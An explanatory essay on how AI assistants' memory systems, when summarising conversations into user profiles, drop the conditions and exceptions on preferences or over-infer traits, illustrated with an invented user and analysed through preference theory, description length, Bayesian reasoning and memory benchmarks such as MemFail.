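# How conditional and context-dependent preferences are lost when dialogue is summarized into a user profile

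## How a conversation becomes a user profile, and what can be lost

Many AI assistants keep notes on the people who use them. A language model condenses what a person has written into a profile, a short description of what that person likes and wants. The assistant receives this profile with each new request, so the person need not explain everything again. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on personalised models with 530 participants, describes adding such information to the prompt as the typical method in deployed systems, and hundreds of millions of people use services that personalise, including ChatGPT and Claude. A profile is far shorter than the transcript, the full text of the conversations, so it must leave some information out, and the conditions under which a preference applies can very easily be lost.

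Ruth, an invented user, writes software. On Monday she asks an assistant about train times, receives four paragraphs, and replies, "Shorter, please. I like short answers, except when I'm debugging code. Then take me through every step." On Friday she writes, "Order a vegetarian pizza for tonight, my guests don't eat meat." The week after, while preparing a talk about her garden, she adds, "And never show me pictures of spiders." She does not mention spiders again. The assistant's profile of her now reads, "Likes short answers; is vegetarian."

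The five-word profile has three errors. Ruth's wish for short answers was a conditional preference, meaning one that holds only in some situations or reverses in some. The profile drops the condition, leaving a rule that applies to crash reports as much as to train timetables. Her pizza order was a one-off remark about a single evening and other people's diets, but the profile records it as a standing trait, a lasting fact about her. This is also an over-inference, a claim that goes beyond anything she said or did. Finally, the profile omits a rare wish, the one about spiders, which she meant to be permanent.

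Some of these losses are worse for her than others. If a reply is too short, she only has to send one more message, but she can't undo seeing a photograph of a tarantula.

### From transcript to answer

Most systems that keep profiles work in four steps: they summarize the conversation, store the result, retrieve entries for a new request, and answer with those entries in the prompt. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of memory failures, is the source of this division. Ruth's preferences can be lost at any step.

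The instructions given to the summarizer, the model that writes the profile, strongly affect which preferences are recorded. *Self-Evolving LLM Memory Extraction Across Heterogeneous Tasks* (2026) contains a prompt under which a preference must appear in at least two separate conversation threads before the model may record it. This rule keeps out noise, and it would correctly exclude Ruth's remark about pizza. But it would also exclude her remark about spiders, because each came up only once. The difference between the two remarks is in their wording, since she wrote "tonight" about the pizza and "never" about the spiders. A prompt in *MemBubble* (2026) makes use of wording. A model receives each extracted memory with its time scope and a verbatim quotation from the user, and has to decide whether it is a clear and stable preference or something else, such as a one-off request for help with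 a task. If the model judges well, it should drop the pizza and keep the spiders.

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the commercial memory system of the same name that looks up the ten stored entries most similar to each new fact. A language model then chooses whether to add the fact, use it to extend an existing entry, delete an entry that it contradicts, or do nothing. Suppose the summarizer has recorded that Ruth "likes short answers" and, after a later debugging session, that she "wants every step explained". If the model treats these as a contradiction, it will delete the older entry, and Ruth will again get four paragraphs when she asks for train times.

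The company has since given up this design. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) reports that overwriting sometimes erased key information from the original fact, and the newer system only adds records. Old and new entries now coexist, so a later step has to reconcile them. On BEAM, a benchmark with very long conversation histories, Mem0 reports scores of 88.3 for following preferences and 35.7 for resolving contradictions at one million tokens (words or pieces of words). Adding without removing also makes mistakes permanent. In the interactive setting of *RALI@iKAT 2026* (2026), a system for conversational search, the profile can only grow, and the paper's sample entry is "I am vegetarian". If a pizza order for guests produced that entry, it would stay in the profile.

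Some developers try to protect exceptions, the cases in which a person's usual preference does not hold. *DyadMem* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the model to preserve still-valid conditions and exceptions when it merges entries. But the model receives only the entries captured earlier, not the dialogue, so it cannot restore a condition that the summarizer dropped.

The next step is retrieval, which selects profile entries to include in the prompt. The common method converts texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, and selects the entries nearest to the request. Say Ruth asks for an illustrated Halloween invitation. An entry about pizza for her guests may be closer to that request than "never show pictures of spiders", so the entry about spiders may be left out. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026)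 proposes measuring how much adding a past message to the prompt raises the probability a model assigns to the reference reply. This method beat embedding search on long histories where preferences matter a great deal, but was only competitive with it where preferences are sparse. A very short profile avoids the problem because all of it fits into every prompt.

Finally, the reader model, which writes the reply with the profile in its prompt, can fail even when the profile is perfect. Ruth pastes an error message and asks why it keeps appearing. Her profile reads "likes short answers, except when debugging", but the reader model does not recognize her question as debugging and gives her a two-line reply.

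Ruth can't tell this apart from the case in which the summarizer dropped the condition unless someone checks the profile. If the condition is missing there, the summarizer lost it. If the condition was in the prompt and the reply ignored it, the reader model made the error. Improving the summarizer won't help if the reader model ignores conditions, and improving the reader model won't help if the condition never reaches it.

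### Forms of profile

Whether a condition survives depends partly on whether the profile has a place for it. Developers use three common forms: a prose description, a list of separate facts, and a template with fixed categories.

A prose profile has the most room for conditions, because any sentence can say when a preference applies. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o write prose portraits of their participants from demographic data, a self-written statement, and past conversations in which the person had chosen some replies and rejected others. Their instructions left less room for conditions than prose allows. The model had to keep each paragraph within 150 words and identify stable patterns across conversations, which favors preferences that recur. It also had to infer hidden preferences, which encouraged over-inference, although the instructions required it to distinguish facts from inferences.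 The portrait of a retired man aged 55 to 64 keeps one qualifier, that he likes neutral and factual replies "particularly on topics that may be contentious or sensitive". But he had also written that people are stronger when they work together, and the portrait turns this into a worldview that ranks collective achievement above individualism, a comparison that wasn't in his statement.

In a list of separate facts, such as Mem0's, a condition can be part of the sentence or have its own field. LangChain's *How to Extract Semantic Memories*, a guide for software developers, defines a fact as a subject, a predicate, an object and an optional context. Ruth's preference fits this format well, with "Ruth" as the subject, "prefers" as the predicate, "short answers" as the object and "not when debugging" as the context. But the context field is empty by default, so a summarizer can leave it blank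 and still produce a valid entry. A condition can also be lost if the summarizer writes the rule and the exception as two entries, because retrieval may return only the rule.

How much of a condition a stored fact keeps also depends on how far the summarizer generalizes. Mem0 gives the example of a customer who orders from the same Thai restaurant every Friday for two months. The company thinks a good memory should conclude that this person loves Thai food and has a regular Friday night spot. Only the second conclusion mentions Friday. Omitting it from the first may be harmless, but it could matter if the customer would never order Thai food on a Tuesday.

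A template is the most restrictive form of profile. LangChain describes it as a single document of named fields and values, for which the developer chooses the fields in advance. In an example from LangChain's *How to Manage User Profiles*, a user says "I speak Spanish too!" and the language field is set to "Spanish". The word "too" implied another language, but a field with one value can't record both. A template also can't record conditions unless a field accepts free text.

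Adding fields to a user profile helps preserve conditional preferences only to a point. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a template with 11 categories and over 300 subcategories, including food allergies, dining patterns and communication style. One category covers "scenario-specific features", which might hold conditions. The system updates the profile after each turn and discards the earlier dialogue, so if a user states a preference and adds a condition three messages later, the system has to connect that condition to a value already in the profile.

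The extraction prompt can narrow a template further. In *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026), a base prompt restricts the model to the listed fields, and the model must assume that a value the user chose frequently is the preference. A wish about spiders is recorded only if someone included a field for it. Ruth's pizza does fit a field, but a choice she made for one night could be recorded as her usual diet. With only one order on file, its value is automatically the most frequent, and because the prompt excludes passing details such as dates and times, the profile may omit the word "tonight".

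### Why systems use profiles at all

An assistant could reread the whole transcript each time, but transcripts grow, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Chhikara and colleagues argue that larger limits only delay the problem, and that a remark about diet gets buried when hours of talk about programming follow it. They report that Mem0 used over 90% fewer tokens than rereading everything and cut response time in the slowest cases by 91%. Mem0 now reports using under 7,000 tokens per request, compared with 25,000 or more for full transcripts. These are a vendor's measurements of its own product, but there is little doubt that it saves tokens and time.

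The efficiency of putting user information in the prompt depends on what it is compared with. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, this approach used 38 times as many tokens as models that had learned people's preferences through training.

Studies differ on whether a model predicts a person's responses more accurately from a generated profile or from their raw history. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) tests predictions of how persuasive a given person will find a text. Raw history led to substantially worse predictions than a generated profile, and adding more records sometimes made them worse still. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, which used people's ratings of opinions, toxicity and moral questions. A person's earlier ratings, given to the model unchanged, carried more information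 than a profile written from them. Selecting and rephrasing seems to help when most of the history is irrelevant and to hurt when most of it is informative.

In either case, people can read the profile. Sorensen and colleagues count this among its main advantages, along with being able to steer the model by editing the text. Ruth could open her profile, see "is vegetarian" and delete it, but she would be much less likely to notice that a line about spiders is missing. Users can therefore correct false entries more easily than omissions. A readable profile may still be unwelcome. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, participants viewed methods that ask people for their preferences more favorably than those that infer them from chat history.

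### Checking a profile against held-out labels

A user profile can read well and still describe the person poorly. To test a profile, researchers withhold some of the person's own judgments, called held-out labels, and check whether a model can predict them from the profile.

Sorensen and colleagues split each rater's ratings at random into two parts, with at least two ratings in each. A language model writes the profile from one part. A second model, which corresponds to the reader model, predicts the ratings in the other part. The researchers measure its loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the answer the person really gave. They repeat the prediction with no information about the person, and again with the raw ratings from which the profile came, training a separate predictor for each case. The share of useful information that the profile keeps is then:

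(loss with no information − loss with the profile) ÷ (loss with no information − loss with the raw ratings)

For example, if the three losses were 1.00, 0.88 and 0.80 (invented numbers), the profile would keep 0.12 of the available 0.20 reduction, or 60%. Comparing the profile with the raw ratings helps show where information was lost. A weak predictor does badly with both, while a gap between the two suggests that the profile left something out or expressed it in a way the predictor could not use.

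Because the measure is an average, rare cases barely affect it. Suppose Ruth has labeled a hundred held-out questions by whether she wants a short or a long answer, and she wants long answers only for the five about debugging. The flat rule "likes short answers" still gets 95 right. And if no held-out label has anything to do with spiders, leaving the wish about spiders out of the profile doesn't change its score.

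### Conditional preferences and changed preferences

In a transcript, a preference that depends on the situation can look the same as one that has changed over time, because in both cases the person says one thing and later says another. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around changes. One simulated user says that he likes pizza, then discovers a gluten allergy and starts looking for gluten-free food. Here the newer statement replaces the older one, and some of the wrong answers in the benchmark's multiple-choice questions are based on outdated preferences.

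The same policy would also serve Ruth badly. After a week of debugging in which she asked five times to see every step, "likes long answers" would replace "likes short answers" in her profile. Once she had fixed the bug and asked about trains, she would get a long answer when she wanted a short one.

The two cases differ in whether the old preference returns when the old situation does. Ruth wants short answers again as soon as her code runs, while the man with the allergy will not return to ordinary pizza. A system can sort out a changed preference using dates alone, but for a conditional one it needs to know the situation in which the person spoke. Without that, dates make the wrong conclusion seem better supported.

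Some exceptions never appear in the transcript. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) keeps a stored preference and a request fixed and varies only the circumstances. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market counter with just enough credit on a wristband for the self-serve urn. The user still prefers hand-poured coffee, but that preference should not decide this order. No summarizer could have recorded the exception, because the user never stated it, so the reader model has to infer it at the time of the request.

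In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose records that store a claim and its evidence, with separate fields for scope (where the preference applies) and status (active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted at the user's request). They argue that without a scope, an instruction for one occasion looks the same as a standing preference, and that overwriting erases the difference between a preference that changed and one that the user withdrew. The record of Ruth's pizza would have the scope "Friday's guests", so the system would not apply it to other occasions. Her debugging exception might one day need both fields. If she grows tired of long explanations even when debugging, the system should retire that exception and keep the general rule.

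## Theory: why a short summary favors flat rules

A flat rule such as "Ruth likes short answers" implies that she would choose the shorter of two replies whatever she was working on. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) call this property preferential independence in *CP-nets*. A feature of an outcome is preferentially independent of the other features if the person ranks its values in the same order no matter what values the others take. Ruth prefers short replies to questions about trains but long ones for crash reports, so her preference about length is not independent of the task, and no flat rule about length can describe it correctly.

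### Two ways to write a condition down

For such cases Boutilier and colleagues propose the conditional preference network, or CP-net. It is a diagram with one node for each feature. An arrow from "task" to "length" means that the task affects which length the person wants, and "task" is then a parent of "length". Each node has a conditional preference table, which contains one row for every combination of the parents' values and ranks the node's own values in each row. In the paper's example, a diner prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. Ruth's table for length has two rows:

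| Task | Ruth's ranking |
|---|---|
| Debugging | long answer over short answer |
| Anything else | short answer over long answer |

Deleting the task column leaves room for only one ranking, and that ranking is the flat rule.

Every row applies only when all else is equal. Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant tables of similar height, wood and price. Similarly, Ruth prefers a short answer to a long one when both are equally correct. A reader model that leaves the platform number out of her train times to save a line violates this unwritten condition.

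Ruth doesn't choose whether her code crashes, and ranking tasks as if she did can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the CP-net records her as indifferent between debugging and other tasks, all else being equal. A long answer while debugging then beats a short answer while debugging, which is as good as a short answer about trains. That beats a long answer about trains, which is as good as a long answer while debugging. The first outcome therefore beats itself, and Boutilier and colleagues show that no consistent ranking can satisfy a network of this kind. The contradiction disappears if the situation fixes the task and Ruth ranks only the lengths. Their procedure for finding the best outcome allows for this, because it takes some features as given and sets each remaining feature to the value the person prefers, given the values of that feature's parents in the network.

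Default logic, which deals with rules that admit exceptions, offers a more compact notation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Ray Reiter introduced default rules, which permit a conclusion as long as it is consistent with what one knows. Antoniou gives an example from German law, under which the authorities usually expel a foreigner who has committed a crime, but not a political refugee. The default and its exception are separate rules. Someone who knows only that a foreigner has committed a crime concludes that the authorities will expel them, and withdraws that conclusion on learning that the foreigner is a political refugee. Ruth's preference also becomes two rules, "give short answers unless something rules them out" and "debugging rules them out".

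With ten yes-or-no conditions, a full conditional preference table has 1,024 rows. A default needs one line, plus one for each exception, and is much closer to how people talk. But a default that has lost its exception is still a complete and valid rule, so the loss isn't visible the way a missing table row would be. A default also applies whenever information is lacking, so if the reader model can't tell whether Ruth is debugging, she gets a short answer. Most written profiles resemble defaults, so they can also lose exceptions without leaving a visible gap.

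Half a condition is sometimes useless. In another example from Boutilier and colleagues, a person wants a red shirt when the jacket and trousers are the same color, and a white shirt when they differ. A profile that includes the jacket's color but not the trousers' isn't enough to tell which shirt the person would want.

### If-then patterns in people

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, report evidence that people's departures from their usual behavior are not mostly random, so a summarizer that discards them as noise may lose conditions that matter. The evidence comes from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. They recorded behavior such as verbal aggression in five situations: another child teased or threatened the child, another child made a friendly approach, an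 adult gave a warning, an adult imposed a time-out, or an adult gave praise.

The researchers scored each child relative to the average for the situation, which removed the effect the situation had on children in general. They then checked whether each child's pattern of highs and lows across situations was similar in two separate samples of occasions. If the variation were only noise, the correlation between the samples would average zero. It averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. One child was far more aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Another was most aggressive when other children were friendly, and about average after a warning. Averaging each child's aggression across situations removes this difference.

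The correlations are modest, so much of the variation may have been noise, and a summarizer that turned every departure from the average into a condition would also make mistakes. Mischel and Shoda accept that averages are useful. They compare them to climate, where knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful but doesn't help much in forecasting a particular day's weather. Their evidence comes from children at a camp, not adults instructing software. It makes it plausible that users have stable conditional preferences but doesn't show how common these are.

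The researchers chose their situations by asking children and staff to tell them everything about a particular child. People added conditions to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses", and the researchers grouped these phrases to find the features that mattered, such as whether the other person was an adult or a child. They avoided defining situations by place, because a pattern tied to the dining hall would predict little outside it. Ruth's condition could be too narrow in the same way, because "when writing Python" might fit all her debugging sessions so far but would fail as soon as she debugged something in another language.

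People may also call themselves consistent when their behavior varies by situation but the pattern of variation is stable. Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed observations of 63 college students. Those who considered themselves consistently conscientious did not behave more uniformly across situations than the rest, but their if-then patterns were stable, with an average correlation near 0.5. The other students' patterns were hardly stable at all. So a user who writes "I'm always brief" may still make exceptions.

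### Rare exceptions in a random test

Even a stable condition is hard to detect if it seldom applies. If debugging makes up 5% of Ruth's requests, as it did among her hundred labeled questions, a perfect profile can beat the flat rule by at most five percentage points.

A researcher who tests the profile on 40 randomly chosen held-out labels may see no difference. Each label has a 95% chance of being ordinary, so about 13% of such tests (0.95^40) contain no exceptions, and another 27% contain exactly one. If debugging makes up only 1% of requests, the chance of a test with no exceptions rises to about 67% (0.99^40). For a 95% chance of including at least one exception, the researcher needs 59 labels when exceptions make up 5% of requests and 299 when they make up 1%.

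Keeping the condition can even lower the score. Suppose the profile includes "except when debugging" and the reader model starts giving long answers to some ordinary questions that mention code. If it does this on more than about 5.3% of ordinary requests, it makes more new mistakes than the condition prevents. A developer who selects profiles by average accuracy would choose the flat rule, even though Ruth would still get a two-line answer about her crash report.

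Sampling labels separately from each situation works better than enlarging the random sample. With 20 debugging requests and 20 others, the flat rule is wrong on half of them. But to build such a test, the researcher has to know the condition in advance, which is easy with an invented user and much harder with a real one.

### When one mistake costs more than another

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose Ruth also orders food through the assistant and loves peanut sauce, except when her nephew is visiting, because he is allergic to peanuts. He is there for one order in a hundred, so the flat rule "loves peanut sauce" is right 99% of the time. Suppose also that a needlessly bland meal counts as a loss of 1 and a meal that makes the nephew ill counts as a loss of 1,000 (both numbers are invented). The flat rule then has an average loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 per order. The opposite rule,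 "never order peanuts", is right only 1% of the time, but its average loss is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, about a tenth as large. A profile that includes both the preference and the exception has no loss, provided the reader model applies it correctly.

More generally, if an exception makes up a fraction f of cases, a flat rule should follow the exception only when a mistake on it is more than (1 − f) ÷ f times as bad as a mistake on an ordinary case. That threshold is 19 times at a frequency of 5% and 99 times at 1%. A terse reply to a crash report is probably not 19 times as annoying as a long reply about trains, so a developer who had to choose one flat rule for Ruth should choose short answers. A mistake about the allergy is easily more than 99 times as bad as an ordinary one.

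A transcript shows how often a situation comes up, but usually not how much harm a mistake would do. A summarizer could count how often Ruth's nephew came to dinner, but it needs outside knowledge to recognize that his allergy matters more than her taste in sauces.

### Minimum description length

The pressure toward flat rules can also be expressed in terms of length, which is closer to the situation of a summarizer with a word limit. The minimum description length principle, as *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) presents it, holds that whichever description of the data is shortest explains them best. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the simplest version as a sum to minimize:

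L(H) + L(D | H)

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down a hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to write down the data given the hypothesis. A more detailed hypothesis takes more bits to write down, but the data then takes fewer.

*Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) explains the idea with two people who have the same table, except that one person's copy lacks the last column. The person with the full table wants to send that column in as few bits as possible. If the column follows a pattern, the sender can divide the rows into groups, state the usual value for each group, and list the exceptions. In Ruth's case, each row is a request, and the missing column gives the length she wanted. The sender can transmit either a flat rule plus a list of the requests for which she wanted a long answer, or a longer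 rule that includes the condition, with no list.

The cost of the list depends on how probable its entries are, because an ideal code uses −log2(p) bits for a message with probability p. At a frequency of 5%, each exception takes about 4.32 bits and each ordinary request about 0.074 bits. The average is:

0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074 ≈ 0.286 bits per request

The clause "except when debugging code" has four words. If each is one of about 33,000 equally likely words, it takes 15 bits, so the clause takes 60. The clause makes the list unnecessary, which saves 0.286 bits per request, so adding it shortens the total description after 60 ÷ 0.286, or about 210 requests. If debugging makes up 1% of requests, the saving is only about 0.081 bits per request, and it takes about 740 requests. In either case, with fewer requests, the flat rule with its list gives the shorter total description, even though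 the condition is true.

This assumes that Ruth is perfectly consistent. If debugging still makes up 5% of her requests but she wants every step in only four out of five debugging requests, the clause explains less, and it takes about 290 requests for its benefit to outweigh its added length.

Quinlan and Rivest apply the principle to decision trees, which sort cases into groups by a series of questions. They regard patterns that appear in only a few cases as insignificant, so these are "omitted from the tree". A tree that fits every known case often does worse on new ones, because it also fits accidents in the data. Ruth's pizza order was such an accident, and a summarizer that ignored it would have served her well.

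In the two-person example, the flat rule loses no information because the sender also transmits the exceptions. A user profile usually contains only the rule, because the summarizer writes something like the hypothesis and discards the list of exceptions. The rule keeps the description of Ruth's requests short, but without the exceptions it describes some of them incorrectly.

A wish that has never affected a choice is the least worth including. None of Ruth's past requests would have produced a picture of a spider, so "Never show pictures of spiders" adds 75 bits at 15 bits per word and saves none in describing those requests, however many there are. The result would differ if the data included what Ruth said as well as what she chose, because the sender would then have to transmit her sentence about spiders anyway.

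The 60-bit figure is an assumption, and Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, which could make the result arbitrary. Quinlan and Rivest add that an inefficient code for trees produces trees that are too small. A profile format is also a code. If it offered a menu of 32 situations, naming one would take 5 bits, and after about 18 requests, instead of 210, Ruth's condition would have saved the bits needed to state it.

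Quinlan and Rivest also describe a version that weights the two parts of the sum differently. As the penalty on exceptions grows without limit, the best tree fits every known case, if such a tree exists. Raising the penalty on large trees without limit instead shrinks the best tree to a single node that always gives the most common answer, which is a flat rule. A strict word limit for a profile resembles this heavy penalty on size.

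But their weight applies equally to all exceptions, so it can't distinguish an allergy from a preference about length. Weighting each exception separately would make that distinction. At a frequency of 1%, an exception takes about 6.6 bits. If the nephew's allergy had a weight of ten, it would count as 66 bits, more than a 60-bit clause, so recording it would lower the total from his first visit. The total would then be a weighted penalty rather than the length of an actual message.

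*Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Gimenez and Mengin, 2024) describes a way to learn CP-nets from sales records using description length. The search can start from a network without any conditions. At each step it considers adding, removing or reversing an arrow, adopts the change that gives the shortest total description, and stops when no change shortens it further. A preference therefore stays flat until there are enough data for a condition to shorten the total description. Gimenez and Mengin tested the method on three sets of Renault sales, each covering between 14,786 and 27,088 cars. It predicted the features of other cars, one at a time, with 85% to 91% accuracy.

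One user's history is much smaller than that, and the Renault records pool many buyers because few people buy enough cars to show a pattern of their own. Gimenez and Mengin also derive an upper bound on the number of examples needed to learn an accurate network. With yes-or-no features, the main factor in this bound quadruples with each additional feature a preference can depend on. This suggests why combined conditions are difficult to learn from a few conversations, though it doesn't prove that every extra condition needs four times the data.

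The same experiments show a risk in more detailed descriptions. Dividing the cars into three groups and learning a network for each raised accuracy to between 88% and 93%. But when the program chose among the three networks at random, accuracy fell to between 63% and 75%, well below the accuracy of a single network for all cars. A reader model faces a similar problem when it has to recognize that Ruth is debugging, although groups of cars are not the same as conditions on one person's preference.

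### How much a single remark proves

With Ruth's pizza, the profile recorded too much. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which one observation should change a belief. Suppose that 5% of users are vegetarian, that vegetarians choose a vegetarian pizza in 90% of their orders (they sometimes order for other people), and that everyone else does so in 15%. These numbers are invented. The probability that Ruth is vegetarian, given one such order, is:

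(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.045 ÷ 0.1875 = 24%

Given the order, she is almost five times as likely to be vegetarian as before, but the odds are still about three to one that she isn't.

This calculation leaves out the reason she gave. Suppose 2% of vegetarians' pizza orders are vegetarian and come with an explanation about guests who don't eat meat, compared with 5% of other people's. The probability that she is vegetarian then falls to about 2%, below the initial 5%. A summarizer that drops "my guests don't eat meat" and records her as vegetarian has discarded evidence against that trait, so in this case losing the condition and over-inferring are the same error.

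Two orders without an explanation raise the probability that the user is vegetarian to 65%, and three raise it to 92%, if the orders are independent. They often aren't, because the same guests may come every Friday. A rule that admits any preference mentioned in two separate conversations would therefore accept "is vegetarian" when its probability is 65% or less.

A single remark can also be enough to indicate a lasting wish. Suppose 3% of users never want to see a spider, and one in 50 of them says so at some point, compared with one in 100,000 other users. A user who sends one such message is then about 98% likely to have the lasting wish. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often people with the wish make the remark than people without it. Hardly anyone writes "never show me pictures of spiders" without meaning it, but many people who eat meat order a vegetarian pizza,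 so the order is weaker evidence that someone is vegetarian.

Even a probability of 24% can be useful to an assistant. If serving meat to a vegetarian is ten times as bad as serving a vegetarian meal to someone who eats meat, the safer choice for Ruth's dinner is vegetarian, because 0.24 × 10 is greater than 0.76. But the entry "is vegetarian" replaces the 24% with certainty. If a later request carries different risks, the assistant might still treat her as a vegetarian and, for example, buy her a year's subscription to a vegetarian cooking magazine.

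### Do language models follow this arithmetic?

These calculations don't establish how a language model writes a profile, and no one has shown that summarizers minimize description length, maximize average accuracy or apply Bayes' rule. Training does reward compression in one sense, because a language model learns to predict text, and Grünwald notes that compression is formally equivalent to a form of prediction. But that text is the training data, not Ruth's history. A summarizer might drop her condition because it was prompted for stable patterns, because it learned from summaries with few qualifications, or because it missed the clause in a long transcript.

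The pizza entry in Ruth's profile conflicts with the theory. At 15 bits per word, "is vegetarian" takes 30 bits to write but saves only about 2.6 bits in describing one order. A summarizer that minimized description length would have left it out, so pressure toward short descriptions can't explain all the errors in the profile.

The theory can be tested. If the pressure to be brief causes the losses, summarizers should drop a condition more often when it rarely applies, when it takes many words to state, and when the word limit is tight. Raising the limit should bring some conditions back. If summarizers lose common and rare conditions equally often, whatever the limit, the cause is probably something else.

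## Experiments that plant a condition and check whether it survives

Transcripts from real users don't list the conditions on their preferences, so if a profile contains none, the summarizer may have lost them or the user may never have had any. Researchers can remove this doubt by writing an invented condition into the text and looking for it afterwards. MemFail (Garg and colleagues) does this with short essays, and *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does it with simulated conversations between a user and an assistant. In both benchmarks, the right answer to each question depends on the condition, so a rule that ignores the condition can't score well just because exceptions are rare.

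### Rules hidden in short essays

In Conditional-Facts, the part of MemFail that deals with conditions, a memory system receives an essay about an invented person or pet who does something only under a certain condition. One character, Sylas, draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation, and the other sentences describe him without any conditions. In a later conversation, someone mentions that Sylas has been meditating and asks whether he would draw a map now. The correct answer is no, but if the system has recorded only "Sylas draws elaborate maps", the reader model will probably answer yes.

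The model that writes the questions has to avoid any that can be answered with common sense, such as whether someone would wear a heavy winter cloak on a sunny afternoon. A suitable question is whether to bring Alex a coffee at 3 p.m., because the answer depends on knowing that Alex avoids coffee before five. The conditions cover many kinds of situation, including the weather, a person's workload and who else is present.

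In the easy variant, one sentence contains the whole rule, so a system can succeed by copying it. The hard variant splits the rule across three sentences, with at least one unrelated sentence between any two of them. For example, one essay mentions a man named Gideon's habit of painting tiny sailboats inside teacups, the childhood keepsakes that make him nostalgic, and the wistful moods in which the habit usually returns. A memory system has to connect all three to recover the rule. Each variant has 100 items, averaging 130 tokens in the easy variant and 189 in the hard one.

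The hard essays can be less strict than the rules behind them. The instructions for writing them prohibit "only when", "unless" and "whenever", and suggest phrases such as "most of the time it happens", but the answer key is still based on the strict rule. If Gideon were cheerful and had found nothing in the attic, the expected answer would be no, although his essay describes only what usually happens. A system that records "usually" may therefore fail even though it has kept the essay's meaning.

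Garg and colleagues attribute any accuracy gap between the easy and hard variants to how the rule is spread across sentences, because both variants use the same character and condition specifications. But the variants differ in other ways too. GPT-4.1-mini generated the easy items and GPT-5-mini the hard ones, and the correct answer is no for 68 of the easy questions and 51 of the hard ones.

### Tracing an error to one step

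After each question, a language model acting as a judge examines everything in the memory, the entries that the system retrieved, and the reply. It makes up to four checks:

| Check | What the judge looks for | Error if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Some trace of the rule in the memory | Storage error |
| Summary | A condition precise enough to decide the question | Summary error |
| Retrieval | The rule among the entries in the prompt | Retrieval error |
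| Reasoning | A correct reply that uses the rule | Reasoning error |

The judge stops at the first check that fails, so a lucky guess doesn't count as a success when the condition is missing from the memory. But an early error also hides later ones. If the summarizer drops "only after a negotiation", the test doesn't show whether the reader model would have respected it. Garg and colleagues report that reasoning errors are close to zero on most tasks, but that rate is a share of all questions. As a share of the questions for which the rule reached the prompt, the rate must be at least as high, and it could be much higher on tasks where few rules did.

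GPT-5-mini both answers the questions and judges the answers. To check its judgments, Garg and colleagues hand-labeled 364 stored facts drawn from all tasks and systems, and its labels matched theirs on 358. In each of the six mismatches, one side labeled the error a summary error and the other labeled it a storage or retrieval error. By the human labels, 106 of the 214 errors came from retrieval, 56 from storage and 52 from summaries. None came from reasoning, so the sample can't show how reliably the model recognizes reasoning errors.

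The distinction between storage and summary errors is also unclear in the easy variant. The paper describes the storage check as permissive, but the judge's prompt for this variant already requires the condition to be in the memory. In one published case, a pet named Pixel watches birds only on the kitchen windowsill. The memory included Pixel, the birds and the kitchen window but not the restriction, and the paper counts this as a storage error. To measure whether a condition survives in the easy variant, it makes sense to add the two kinds of error together, because in both cases the condition is missing from the memory.

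### A threshold of 8 out of 10

In another published case, a condition is lost but its subject is kept. Thorne builds miniature clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. Someone later reports that his motivation is about 5 and asks whether he will start one. The system retrieves an entry about the automatons and another about a motivation chart on his workshop wall, with stickers for weeks when his focus spikes. The reader model replies that he probably won't begin a full new build but might tinker.

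The case passes the storage check because the memory mentions both the automatons and his motivation, but it fails the summary check because no entry contains the threshold. The judge therefore attributes the error to the summary rather than to the reader model, which never received the threshold.

The reply is closer to the truth than it would have been with only the flat rule "Thorne builds automatons," which favors a yes. The entry about the chart led the reader model to lean toward no. That entry would have helped little if Thorne's motivation had been 7, because the answer would then depend on exactly where the threshold lies. Garg and colleagues publish Thorne's rule but not his essay, so if he belongs to the hard variant, the essay may have been vaguer than the rule.

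Several other published cases follow the same pattern:

| Rule | What the memory kept | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Captain Aurelio recites a proverb only when someone offers him black tea | He has a ritual proverb, and one version of it mentions a cup | Summary error |
| Pixel watches birds only on the kitchen windowsill | Pixel is often drawn to the kitchen window | Storage error |
| Nacho, a terrier, barks at passersby only from the upstairs balcony | He usually barks from the upstairs balcony | Reasoning error |
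| Marek gives his wooden coin only to friends of at least seven years | After seven years he is usually ready to give it | Reasoning error |

In the last three cases, "only" has become "often" or "usually". This is a milder loss than dropping the condition, but it can still produce a wrong answer. When a delivery person arrived while Nacho was downstairs, the reader model predicted that he would probably trot up to the balcony and bark from there. That prediction contradicts the original rule. The paper attributes the error to the reader model, although the word "usually" in the memory already allowed it.

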